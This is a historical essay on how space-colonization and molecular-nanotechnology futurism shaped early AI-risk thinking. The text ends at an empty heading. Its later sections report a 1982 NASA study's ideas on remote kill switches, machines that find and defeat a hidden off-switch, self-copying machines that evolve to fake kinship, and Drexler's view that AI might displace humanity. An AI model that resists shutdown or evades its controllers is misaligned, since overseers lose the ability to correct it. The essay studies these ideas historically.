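# How space-colonization and nanotechnology futurism shaped early thinking about AI risk

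## What were the space-settlement and nanotechnology movements, and who belonged to both?

Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, many of the people who first argued that intelligent machines could be dangerous belonged to two small, mostly American movements. Advocates of space settlement followed the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed large communities in rotating orbital habitats built with material from the Moon and asteroids. Advocates of nanotechnology wanted to manufacture goods by placing atoms and molecules precisely, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler began to propose around 1980. His idea is called molecular nanotechnology to distinguish it from the materials science that most researchers now call nanotechnology.

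The nanotechnology movement grew largely out of the space-settlement movement. Drexler worked for O'Neill as a student, and the institute that Drexler later co-founded looked for its first supporters among space enthusiasts. In *California Dreamin’*, the historian W. Patrick McCray calls both men "visioneers", a word he made from "visionary" and "engineer". A visioneer imagines a society remade by some technology, does the engineering studies for it, and then seeks money and followers. McCray adds that such people asked whether a thing was possible, but seldom whether it was needed or would make money.

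### O'Neill's plan

In March 1972 the Club of Rome, a think-tank of businesspeople, politicians, economists and scientists, presented a report called *The Limits to Growth*. Its grim forecasts came from a computer model of population, industry and resources. Scientists and economists attacked the method, but the report set off a fierce argument over whether societies would have to stop growing, regulate their populations and perhaps give up some personal freedom. O'Neill promoted space settlement to the public as the way to avoid these limits. According to Cooper's *Interstellar Visioneers* (2013), he saw three choices for humanity: stagnation, annihilation or expansion into space.

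The idea is older than the report. In the autumn of 1969 O'Neill, who taught at Princeton and had tried unsuccessfully to become an astronaut, asked his best physics students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilization. He took the expansion for granted. He thought it would be better to build in open space, because lifting people and cargo off even a small planet such as Mars takes a great deal of energy.

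*The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) explained how large communities could live in space. Sunlight would supply energy, the Moon and the asteroid belt would supply materials, and rotation would stand in for gravity. A full-size community would consist of two linked cylinders, each about four miles across and perhaps 16 miles long, with alternating strips of land and window along the inside wall. The spin would press people against the wall with an acceleration of 4π²R/T², where R is the radius and T is the time of one turn. O'Neill's figures of 3,200 metres and 114 seconds give about 9.7 metres per second squared, which is close to Earth's gravity. He assumed only 1970s technology and based the strength of the steel on suspension-bridge cables from the 1920s.

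O'Neill's timetable was less cautious. He thought a first community of 10,000 people could be ready in 1988 and a full-size one in 2008. From about 2014, the number of colonies would double every six years, as the workforce of each "parent" colony built a "daughter". He put the eventual ceiling on human numbers at 20,000 or more times the 1974 population. World population was doubling every 35 years, and at that rate it would multiply 20,000-fold in a little over 500 years. On his figures, then, space settlement would only postpone the limits to growth.

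O'Neill estimated the cost of the first colony at about $30 billion. McCray notes that the estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections, but that it did not look absurd at the time. Apollo had cost about $25 billion, and analysts thought that President Nixon's plans for energy self-sufficiency could cost $500 billion. By late 1974 O'Neill was also proposing that the colonists pay for the colony by building solar power satellites, large collectors that beam energy to Earth, and selling the electricity.

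Journals rejected O'Neill's work for years, so he took it to university audiences. In May 1974 he held a small meeting at Princeton with seed money from the Point Foundation, started by *Whole Earth Catalog* founder Stewart Brand. *The New York Times* covered the meeting on its front page. O'Neill's article in *Physics Today* appeared that September. He then took part in summer studies with NASA, was invited to testify before Congress, and appeared on the talk shows of Merv Griffin and Johnny Carson. His book *The High Frontier* won Phi Beta Kappa's award for the best science book of 1977.

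Brand ran the plan in his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, and readers who believed that small is beautiful, including some of his friends, reacted with horror. I think a later objection is harder to answer. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of McCray's book on the visioneers, points out that anyone who moved to an early colony to escape the Club of Rome's limits would have faced far tighter limits there.

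### The L5 Society

In August 1975 Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, then married and known as the Hensons, incorporated the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to promote O'Neill's ideas. They ran it from a corner of their small electronics company. The society was named after L5, one of two points on the Moon's orbit that are equally far from the Earth and the Moon, where an object can stay without burning fuel. Its stated long-range aim was to disband "in a mass meeting at L5". Brandt-Erichsen, a former officer of the society, recalls in *Brief History of the L5 Society* (1994) that members expected to live in space themselves.

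More than two-thirds of the society's members were under 35, most were single men, and about 70 percent had college degrees. A chapter at a Pasadena high school grew to about thirty members, including Carl Feynman, son of the physicist Richard Feynman. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, adds that the society drew environmentalists and advocates of utopian communities who had shown no earlier interest in space, and that surveys found an unusually high share of libertarians. Some people turned up at the Tucson office with everything they owned, and Carolyn recalled telling one of them that she could not turn his pool table into a starship.

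Estimates of the L5 Society's membership vary. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000 members. Michaud gives 126 in November 1975, about 3,000 in 1978 and about 9,500 in 1984. Citizendium's *L5 Society*, which began as a Wikipedia page, gives about 10,000 when the society merged with the National Space Institute, a more conventional group associated with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and 25,000 for the institute. Mark Hopkins, who negotiated the merger for L5, writes in the National Space Society's *The Merger* (2012) that the institute was 2.4 times as large as L5, which is close to the ratio of those two figures.

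The society was small by any count, but my guess is that McCray's maximum membership figure fits its first six years and not its last six. The *Reason* review puts membership at 4,000 in 1981, and the society later recruited science-fiction readers by mail and absorbed smaller space groups. Brandt-Erichsen mentions a database of close to 10,000 members as early as the 1980 lobbying campaign, but Michaud reports that the campaigners also used lists lent by other organizations, so some of those names may not have been members.

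The L5 Society was also vocal, and two of its members who lobbied Congress, Drexler and his future wife, Christine Peterson, matter for what came later. In 1979 the United Nations was close to adopting a treaty on the Moon that L5's leaders thought would discourage private mining in space and so delay settlement. The society hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, who trained a handful of members, including Drexler and Peterson, to brief congressional staff. The United States never signed the treaty, and L5 counted this as its great victory, although Michaud thinks Congress cared mainly about seabed mining, where a similar treaty was under negotiation.

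The society lost its next fight in 1980, when Congress declined to restore $5.5 million for research on solar power satellites, which were expected to provide the colonists' income. A detailed scenario in a 1977 NASA study had also assumed that the Space Shuttle would make launches much cheaper and fly 60 times a year, but neither happened. Michaud finds that the society's literature mentioned colonies less and less often after that. In 1987 the society merged into what is now the National Space Society.

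### Drexler, assemblers and replicators

Drexler had been involved in the space-settlement movement from the start. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he was already thinking about large-scale industry in space. He asked the physicist Philip Morrison whom to talk to, and Morrison sent him to O'Neill. Drexler commented on a draft of the *Physics Today* article, helped plan the 1974 meeting, became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies and later sat on L5's board. Between 1975 and 1982 he published on asteroid mining and on solar sails, which are propelled by the pressure of sunlight. "I probably won't die on this planet," he wrote in a letter that Brand printed in 1977.

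In the late 1970s Drexler's attention moved from space settlements to molecular machines. He had read a 1959 talk by Richard Feynman on how far machines could shrink within the laws of physics, and he was following the new field of protein engineering. Living cells contain molecular machines made of protein, and in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* he argued that engineers could make their own molecular devices if they learned to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes. Those devices could build a second generation of machines, and eventually this process would lead to machines that make objects to precise atomic specifications.

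Two terms from this work recur throughout the later debate. An *assembler* is a hypothetical molecular machine that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. Drexler claimed that such a machine could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. A *replicator* is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium. O'Neill's colonies, with existing colonies building new ones every six years, would also have been replicators if one counts the people inside as part of the machinery.

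An assembler needs several other things to copy itself. In a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler listed them: chemicals for materials and energy, other tiny machines to process the chemicals, and a set of instructions. He imagined the instructions as a long molecule with bumps along it, like a punched paper tape. A reader would turn the pattern of bumps into movements of the assembler's arms. The tape would have to describe the assembler, the reader, the other machines and the tape itself. One device could then become two, and two become four, which is why Drexler expected manufacturing to become very cheap and thought it could become very dangerous.

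In 1985 Drexler and Peterson moved to Silicon Valley, where he finished *Engines of Creation*, published the next year with the subtitle *Challenges and Choices of the Last Technological Revolution*. Readers remember it as the founding book of nanotechnology, but it also covers artificial intelligence, life extension, self-copying machines, computer networks and space. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the best-known AI researchers of the time, wrote the foreword, in which he calls the book the "best attempt so far" to prepare people for what they might become through new technology. Minsky later supervised Drexler's doctorate.

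Chemists were less enthusiastic about Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. *Drexler's Engines of Creation Probes Consequences of Design at the Nano Level*, published in 1988 in CDA News, a newsletter on computer-aided molecular design, pairs two short reviews of the book. Bruce Gelin, the publisher, complained that it contained no real chemical reasoning and treated atoms and molecules as purely mechanical parts, though he still thought its questions deserved an answer. Martin Rinard, a Stanford graduate student who had taken a course with Drexler, was more impressed by the designs. Drexler built in large margins for error, and Rinard accepted that the devices would work if the mathematical models behind them were roughly right. But he objected that nobody knew how to build the first assembler, and that Drexler's chain of successively better ones was too sketchy for anyone to judge.

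### The Foresight Institute and its supporters

Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for molecular nanotechnology and related inventions. According to McCray, they recruited first from the community they knew best, the pro-space movement. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped start the institute, told McCray that they used L5 as "a mine for lessons learned", and one of the lessons was to be less of a mass movement.

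The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists the institute's directors and advisors, so the overlap among the people in charge is easy to check. The first three people in this table were the directors, and the other four were the advisors.

| Name | Part in the space movement | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| K. Eric Drexler | O'Neill's research assistant; L5 board | Molecular nanotechnology, hypertext |
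| Christine Peterson | L5 activist and lobbyist | Environmental uses of nanotechnology |
| James Bennett | L5 member; co-founder of rocket companies | Libertarian politics |
| Stewart Brand | Started the foundation that backed the 1974 meeting | Publishing, business forecasting |
| Arthur Kantrowitz | Chairman of L5's board in 1984 | Physics |
| Gerald Feinberg | – | Physics, cryonics |
| Marvin Minsky | – | Artificial intelligence, cryonics |

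Five of the seven had a history in space settlement. The other two advocated cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Cryonicists had taken an early interest in nanotechnology because machines that could repair individual cells were the first concrete answer to how a frozen body might be revived. Interest also spread from nanotechnology to cryonics. According to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*, Drexler persuaded Henson, L5's co-founder, to take up cryonics in 1985.

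Among ordinary supporters, as opposed to directors and advisors, the computer industry mattered at least as much as the space movement. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, became a backer after reading *Engines of Creation*. His interest was partly commercial, since anyone designing objects atom by atom would need software. Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus, was another early donor. Bennett remembered a more typical donor as a programmer who gave a few thousand dollars after making two or three million when his employer went public. Peterson's explanation was that such people already controlled bits exactly and loved the idea of doing the same with atoms.

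Computer scientists also gave Drexler a place in academia. In the spring of 1988 he taught a ten-week course at Stanford, "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering", to about fifty students. "Exploratory engineering" is his term for working out what physical law permits before anyone can build it. Nils Nilsson of the computer science department sponsored the course, and in October 1989 the same department hosted Foresight's first conference on nanotechnology. At MIT, a Nanotechnology Study Group met twice a month in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke there in December 1987 on the possibility of tiny machines running out of control. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on Drexler's doctoral thesis, the best computer science book of 1992.

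AI researchers were hearing about self-copying machines from Drexler in their own departments when many chemists were unwilling to listen to him. Whether this shaped their later views on AI is disputed.

### Leary's slogan and the extropians

Timothy Leary, the psychologist famous for promoting LSD, had tied several of these interests together ten years before *Engines of Creation*. After his release from prison in 1976, he toured with a programme called SMI²LE, short for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. A small Berkeley group called the Network promoted it, and Leary supported the L5 Society and brought in some of its early members. O'Neill, a physicist with a budget to defend before Congress, understandably kept his distance, but the slogan fairly described what many of his admirers wanted. The reviewer in *Reason* recalls discovering both L5 and life extension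 through Leary's books.

A later group, the extropians, turned this mixture into a philosophy. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, using the title to mean the opposite of entropy, and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The extropians were transhumanists, who held that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists More's principles, which began with "boundless expansion" and included self-transformation and "spontaneous order", a libertarian term that More later replaced with "open society". The principles clearly resemble Leary's three aims, though this does not show that More got them from Leary.

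Bostrom thinks the institute's most important product was probably its email list, where strangers argued about nanotechnology, space, AI and uploading minds into computers. He says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but names the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars. Bostrom was himself a participant in the movement, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He describes the space, cryonics and futurism groups of the 1970s and 1980s as often isolated from one another, whereas McCray sees considerable overlap. They can both be right, because the same few people sat on several boards, while an ordinary member of a local L5 chapter may never have met a cryonicist.

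By the late 1990s the groups communicated routinely. In October 1997 More forwarded Foresight Institute's *Foresight Electronic Newsletter #3* (1997) to the extropians' list. In May 2000 Foresight started a blog called Nanodot to report progress towards atomically precise manufacturing, but the first post was about artificial intelligence. It announced a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in which a young extropian named Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how to build a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own code.

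## What did space planners expect from machines that think and copy themselves?

Twenty years before Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI", four members of a NASA summer study designed a "seed" factory for the Moon that would grow by building more of its own machinery. The shared word isn't evidence that he borrowed anything from them. But the four had to work out how a machine could copy itself and what might stop it, and they took up those questions because of NASA's budget.

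### Why space industry seemed to need intelligent machines

O'Neill's first plans relied on crews. One 1977 proposal had 25 people setting up a lunar supply base in four months. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, put the price of reaching low Earth orbit at about $10,000 a kilogram as late as 2004, or $10 million for every ton of food, shielding or machinery. In *Realization*, the part of the study's report about carrying out its plans, the NASA team also pointed to the costs of keeping crews alive and paying people on Earth to run the missions.

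Remote control was the obvious alternative. A patient operator on Earth could control a machine on the Moon, since a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A signal's round trip to the asteroid belt takes from about 20 minutes to over an hour, so a machine there would have to deal with problems such as a jammed drill by itself.

Even uncrewed machines would be too slow if every one of them had to come from Earth. In June 1979 NASA's advisers met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and one working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment and about $1 billion. The group estimated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, but that a factory that first built more factories would need less than 20. The comparison is sound, because a factory that doubled every year would reach 6,000 times its original capacity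 in under 13 years and could then make all the cells in one more.

Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, spent most of the workshop with this group. That September he told the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco that the technology for self-copying machines already existed and that development might take about a decade. *Omni* magazine reported that the speech embarrassed some NASA officials, who said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for such machines.

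### The seed factory

The plan came out of a study the next summer, which brought 65 scientists, engineers and others to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks. Its leaders had quietly decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but Frosch came in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, then broke away to form their own team. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their work came to dominate the final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Freitas co-wrote that history and co-edited the report, so he is not a neutral source, but the report does give the team a very long chapter.

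The team proposed to land a 100-ton "seed" of machinery on the Moon. Robots would level the ground, melt lunar soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and set up a round factory 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Inside, one group of machines would extract chemical elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into products or additions to the factory. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components every year.

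Freitas and Zachary (1981) did not derive these round numbers from a detailed design. They chose 100 tons because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, it fell within the range of earlier estimates, and Frosch had already been using it in public. They also found that some equipment, such as the acid plant for processing soil, would not shrink much further. They chose the one-year copying time in a similar way and called their figures for the components crude estimates.

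### Von Neumann's machine and the problem of closure

The team could draw on a theory of self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann had begun after the Second World War. As Freitas and Gilbreath present it, such a machine should have four properties:

1. *Logical universality*: it can perform any computation that a general-purpose computer can.
2. *Construction capability*: it can handle the kinds of information, energy and material that it consists of.
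3. *Constructional universality*: given an unlimited supply of a fixed set of parts, it can build any finite machine that those parts can form.
4. *Self-reproduction*: it consists of those same parts, so if it has a description of itself, it can build a copy.

Von Neumann's informal version, the kinematic machine, moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either joins it to the others or throws it back if it is the wrong one. Once the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto a blank one inside the new body and switches the new machine on.

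Von Neumann's machine follows the tape to build the body and then, in the last step, copies the tape as it stands, so the tape never has to describe itself. This answers an old objection from sceptics, who argued that a machine's complete description of itself would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann gave a rigorous proof for a second model, a grid of squares in which each square can be in one of 29 states. He largely left aside whether a line of such machines could improve from one generation to the next.

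In the kinematic model, the machine has a supply of ready-made parts. A lunar factory would have to make every part from soil and sunlight, as well as the machines that make the parts and the machines that make those machines. Engineers call this problem *closure*. Freitas and Zachary divided it into closure of matter, energy and information, and added that a factory must be able to make each part, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

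They also gave a condition for the list of parts to be finite. Suppose making each part on the list requires, on average, r new parts that are not yet on it. A list of n parts then grows to n(1 + r + r² + ...), which equals n/(1 − r) if r is less than 1 and is infinite otherwise. The list doubles if r is 0.5 and grows tenfold if r is 0.9. Human industry as a whole achieves closure, since machines and their operators make all the world's machines. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and the plan depended on one of about 100 tons being possible.

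An easier option was a factory that got some of its parts from Earth. Studies of ordinary space factories had concluded that lunar material could supply 90 to 96 percent of what they needed. Earth would send the rest, mainly light, intricate items such as microchips and ball bearings, which engineers called "vitamin parts". If factories copy themselves, though, the shipments must grow with the number of factories. At 96 percent closure, each new 100-ton factory needs four tons from Earth, and growing from one factory to 1,024 takes about 4,100 tons. Freitas and Zachary treated vitamin parts as a matter of cost, but the parts would also have been a means of control, because stopping the shipments would have stopped the growth.

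### The robot demonstration

In *Realization*, the team proposed starting with a much simpler demonstration on Earth. A robot arm with a computer would take ready-made sections from a parts store and assemble a second robot. It would plug in the new robot's power cord, copy its own software onto a diskette, insert it and press the start button. The second robot would then build a third, which the team called passing the "Fertility Test". Bolts would hold the robots together so they could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration. The team thought this would take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million in 1980 dollars.

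The demonstration would have avoided the hard part of self-reproduction, which is making the parts from raw material. Von Neumann had pointed out that anyone can make self-reproduction trivial by starting with complicated enough parts, and the team's own example was a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot. Assembling a robot from circuit cards and finished arm joints is less trivial than that, but still far from making one out of lunar soil. The team knew this, and in its second stage the robots would assemble the sections from motors, gears and chips. Only in the third would they build the machines that make those components, and closure would then become a practical problem.

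NASA never paid for the first stage. Frosch left when the Reagan administration took office in 1981, and the new leadership declined to fund the work. SSI (1995), the newsletter of the Space Studies Institute that O'Neill founded, reported considerable theoretical progress on self-replication since 1980 but relatively little practical work. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of the subject, nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early writers imagined.

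### The arithmetic of doubling

The appeal of these machines, and much of the later fear of them, comes from one formula. If a machine and all its copies each take a time T to make one new copy, then after a time t their number is

N = 2^(t/T).

The proposed lunar factory would double every year, whereas the assembler Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An assembler made of a billion atoms would weigh roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

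| Starting machine | Doublings | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, 100 tons | 10 | 10 years | 1,024 factories, about 100,000 tons |
| Lunar factory, 100 tons | 20 | 20 years | About a million factories, 105 million tons |
| Assembler | 36 | 10 hours | About 69 billion assemblers, 1.4 milligrams |
| Assembler | About 65 | 18 hours | One ton of assemblers |
| Assembler | About 138 | 38 hours | The mass of the Earth |

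The assemblers' total mass remains negligible for more than half of the first day, but once it reaches a ton, it takes only 20 more hours to grow to the mass of a planet. Later fears of "gray goo", runaway replicators that consume the living world, start from this kind of calculation.

Freitas and Zachary calculated that the lunar factories would multiply even faster if they cooperated. If all N factories work together on the next one, they finish it in 1/N of a year, so reaching N factories takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N years. For large N this sum is about the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58, so the number of factories grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2. From this they predicted an annual output of a million tons after ten years and more than four billion tons after 18 years. They took four billion tons to be roughly the world's annual industrial output.

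Neither formula accounts for energy, heat, raw materials or transport. If building a kilogram of assemblers takes as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal releases, about 30 million joules, the last doubling on the way to one ton would draw 15 megawatts, nearly nine times the power planned for the lunar seed. On the same assumption, the last doubling on the way to the mass of the Earth would draw more than 200 times the Sun's total output, and the machines would also have to get rid of the waste heat, so the last row of the table is not a realistic forecast.

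Space on the ground is another limit. Freitas and Zachary cited a geometrical argument that factories packed side by side on a surface soon surround one another, after which growth can continue only at the edge and the total rises with the square of time. They replied that roads and supply channels could keep the inner factories working. Von Tiesenhausen was less sure, and expected factories in the middle of a field to run out of raw material and switch to assembling parts made by others.

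### What the NASA team wrote about control

The team had little time to study the wider consequences and called its pages on them a blueprint for further study. Even so, Freitas and Gilbreath include a discussion of AI as a possible enemy that is surprisingly frank for a NASA publication. The team wrote that artificial intelligences "could conceivably become adversaries" whether or not they could reproduce, and that replicators might become a threat whether or not they were intelligent. The fear was much older, and *The Next Evolution* finds it in Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century writing.

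The team began with the difficulty of specifying what the machines should do. People want machines to do what is good for them, but may forget to specify it or may not know how. The team's example was a literal-minded idiot who, if told to drive a bulldozer into the parking lot, would do so even if the lot were full of cars. The team thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them, were an excellent description of what was needed but no help in achieving it.

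Building the rules into permanent hardware would not be enough. A machine that could survive in rough surroundings would probably have to change its own programs, and one that could repair itself could rewire whatever held the rules. Leaving that hardware out of the machine's description of itself would not help either, because Laing had shown that a machine could in principle copy itself by inspecting its own structure. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee that an intelligent, conscious replicator would behave well, just as nobody could guarantee it of a person. It added that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that the machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than humans do. It gave no argument for this, and the preceding paragraphs seem to count against it.

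The team had more practical proposals for large factories. A factory's instructions could limit it to a set number of copies, and controllers on Earth could cut its main power with a radio signal. Cutting the power would be fairly easy because a factory, unlike an animal, generates its energy in one place. Machines of between 100 and 10,000 kilograms might be harder to stop once there were many of them. The team suggested making these machines infertile when crowded, or building "predator" machines to take them apart.

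It did not expect people to be able to pull the plug in every case. Societies come to depend on their machines, and the team asked whether anyone could "unplug" the Social Security Administration. An intelligent machine might also learn to protect its plug, as people learn to defend themselves. The team therefore asked what the simplest machine would be that could find and defeat a switch hidden inside it. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

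- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself.

Whether these four would be enough was "an urgent subject for further research". The team thought a machine's resistance to being switched off would come from learning, or from survival instincts that designers might have to give it. It did not argue that a machine would resist because shutdown would get in the way of its other goals.

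The team also worried that self-copying machines would evolve. If one factory happened to concentrate on copying itself and neglected its other work, its descendants would soon outnumber the rest. Machines that helped their own kind and dismantled strangers would spread in the same way, even if no one had programmed them to do so, and machines that faked the signs of kinship would spread after them. This argument requires only copying with occasional changes, not intelligence. The team thought it might apply better to machines than to people, because machines really do run on instructions that they pass to their offspring. The team also suggested that if the machines became sophisticated enough, people might no longer have the right to command them.

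In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, von Tiesenhausen (1982) took up the engineering side on his own and divided control into three systems. An autonomous system compares the factory's internal state with a fixed model and corrects any deviation. An external system responds to the surroundings with stored programs and can learn a limited number of new ones. An optional intelligent system reasons about unforeseen situations. He wanted the intelligent system to have no access to the autonomous one, and only to coordinate and amplify the work of the external one. Preset instructions would limit replication, and factories could then dismantle their reproductive machinery and reuse the parts.

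Von Tiesenhausen's stated aim was to keep the intelligent system from disturbing vital functions, though his scheme resembles an early plan for containing an AI. He did not ask whether the system might find a way around the block, although he had belonged to the team that raised this problem. He ended with a list of unanswered questions, the last of which was how far and at what points humans would intervene.

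### Why the Moon and not the Earth

The team thought that putting replicators in space would partly address their dangers. A compact replicator loose on Earth could compete with people for space and energy and "smother us in its waste products". In *Realization*, the team judged autonomous replicators less practical and "possibly even undesirable" on Earth, but saw room for them to multiply in space. The physicist Freeman Dyson had made the same point in a 1972 lecture, saying that the true realm of self-reproducing machines would be the parts of the solar system inhospitable to people.

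Distance protects the Earth only as long as the machines stay where they are, and the team hoped that the lunar factory would build seeds for other worlds. It imagined a "chain reaction of organization" spreading across the universe at nearly the speed of light, and presented this as good because life would become common where it now seems rare. The team also quoted a 1974 prediction that machines would drive carbon-based life to extinction, but called it unduly pessimistic. It preferred the prospect of humans and machines living in symbiosis, though it admitted that nobody knew the outcome.

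The team did want someone to study the question. It drafted a sample call for research proposals with 24 topics, most of them in robotics, manufacturing and mining. The twelfth topic was "consciousness, goal-directed behavior, and free will in large-scale systems". The team recommended sending the call to departments of philosophy and law as well as engineering.

### Would robots replace the settlers?

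O'Neill wanted more automation but saw no need for machines that could operate without people. Workshops at his institute between 1978 and 1980 considered partly self-copying lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons that would double every 90 days, at a cost of well under $10 billion. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the participants judged full machine autonomy "uneconomical and unnecessary", because people on Earth could control many of the jobs by radio and video. They considered only the repairman indispensable in space. In 1990 O'Neill still wanted to copy only the heavy, repetitive equipment and send the light, complicated parts from Earth.

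O'Neill's book *2081*, published in 1981, takes a similar view of the next hundred years. According to the National Space Society, the book's five "drivers of change" are computers, automation, space colonies, energy and communications. The book has a robot butler, but O'Neill expected the computers of 2081 to be vastly improved versions of existing ones, not truly intelligent or creative minds. He did describe self-copying robots that could destroy a civilization, but in a thought experiment about aliens, not in his forecast for machines on Earth.

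Some L5 members had a more immediate concern, that robots able to build the solar power satellites would remove the economic reason for sending O'Neill's colonists. In *Space and Advanced Technology*, an article for the society's magazine *L5 News*, Drexler (1984) wrote that advocates of settlement had commonly seen AI and robots as threats because they might compete with humans in space. This is weak evidence of what the members thought, since Drexler named nobody and was about to argue against this view. But he helped edit the magazine, so he was in a good position to know.

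Drexler replied that the same machines would make space cheap. Spacecraft were expensive because engineering them was costly and workers built only a few, by hand. AI systems that could do engineering would transform industry on the ground before robots could replace people in orbit. By the time machines could do the settlers' work, they could also build affordable ships and settlements, and "it will suffice that some want to go". Drexler thus answered the worry about cost but accepted that settlers might have no economic purpose. A more recent plan by David W. Jensen involves the same trade-off. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* describes how a few seed robots would build more robots and turn an asteroid into a home for people.

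Drexler also told his fellow space enthusiasts that their field might not matter very much. He expected engineering AI to speed up design many times over at some point, probably within the five to ten years it took to develop one generation of space hardware. This AI would also hasten the arrival of assemblers, and soon after they arrived, the space programme's own earlier progress would make little difference. The timing of large-scale settlement might therefore depend more on AI and biochemistry than on rockets. He thought the chief challenge was to survive as a free civilization until then, and warned that without great care "we may not survive the arrival of assembler technology".

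## What dangers did Engines of Creation see in replicators and thinking machines?

In 1984 Drexler's warning about assemblers took up a few lines of an article on spacecraft. Two years later he gave the subject two chapters of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival". They discuss self-copying machines and thinking machines together, partly because he expected each to speed up the development of the other. AI would help engineers design assemblers, and assemblers would build much faster computers for AI to run on.

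### AI as an engineer

In an earlier chapter, "Thinking Machines", Drexler separates *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world, from *social AI*, which deals with human minds. A machine needs social AI to pass for a person in conversation, but not to design a rocket engine. He thought technical AI could transform engineering even if nobody ever built a machine that seemed human.

Drexler's best example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat gave it the rules of a war game in which players design a fleet within a budget. The program ran overnight, designing fleets and testing them in simulated battles, and each morning Lenat threw out the poor ones. The final fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981, and a very different one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat credited the program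 with about 40 percent of the result and himself with the rest.

Drexler thought an electronic brain might work about a million times as fast as a human one, because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which reach about 100 metres a second at most. At that rate, an engineer's year of work would take half a minute. If AI systems could build better AI systems, Drexler expected "an explosion of capability with effects hard to anticipate". He mentions this in a single sentence, in a passage about what governments might do with AI. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same process in 1965.

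### Why winning proves nothing

Drexler argued that replicators built with assemblers could do everything organisms do, and more, because they would have better parts. Evolution settled long ago on DNA, RNA and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, and it cannot start again with something better, but engineers can. Assemblers could build everything that ribosomes build and much more. Drexler compared this to early transistor computers, which soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because they had better parts.

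In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants and leave animals nothing to eat. Tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", he wrote in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He reported that people who followed nanotechnology already called this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name emphasized that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

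Drexler then applied the same reasoning to minds. Brains are stuck with the slow hardware evolution gave them, while people, and later machines, can keep improving machine hardware. AI systems working together could out-think whole societies. Depending on their goals, they might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity. In both cases, he insisted, winning would show only an ability to compete. People value a world rich in living things and ideas, and they have no reason to value whatever happens to replace it. This was his answer to anyone who thought that machines able to supplant people must be better than them.

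The parallel is weaker for AI. A replicator needs no motive to be dangerous, since it only has to find energy and materials and make copies faster than anything can destroy them. An AI would displace people only if it had goals that led it to do so, and Drexler did not explain why it might acquire them. He concluded that people must find ways to make thinking machines "law-abiding citizens", which assumes that the machines will have their own aims but gives little indication of what those would be.

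### States that no longer need people

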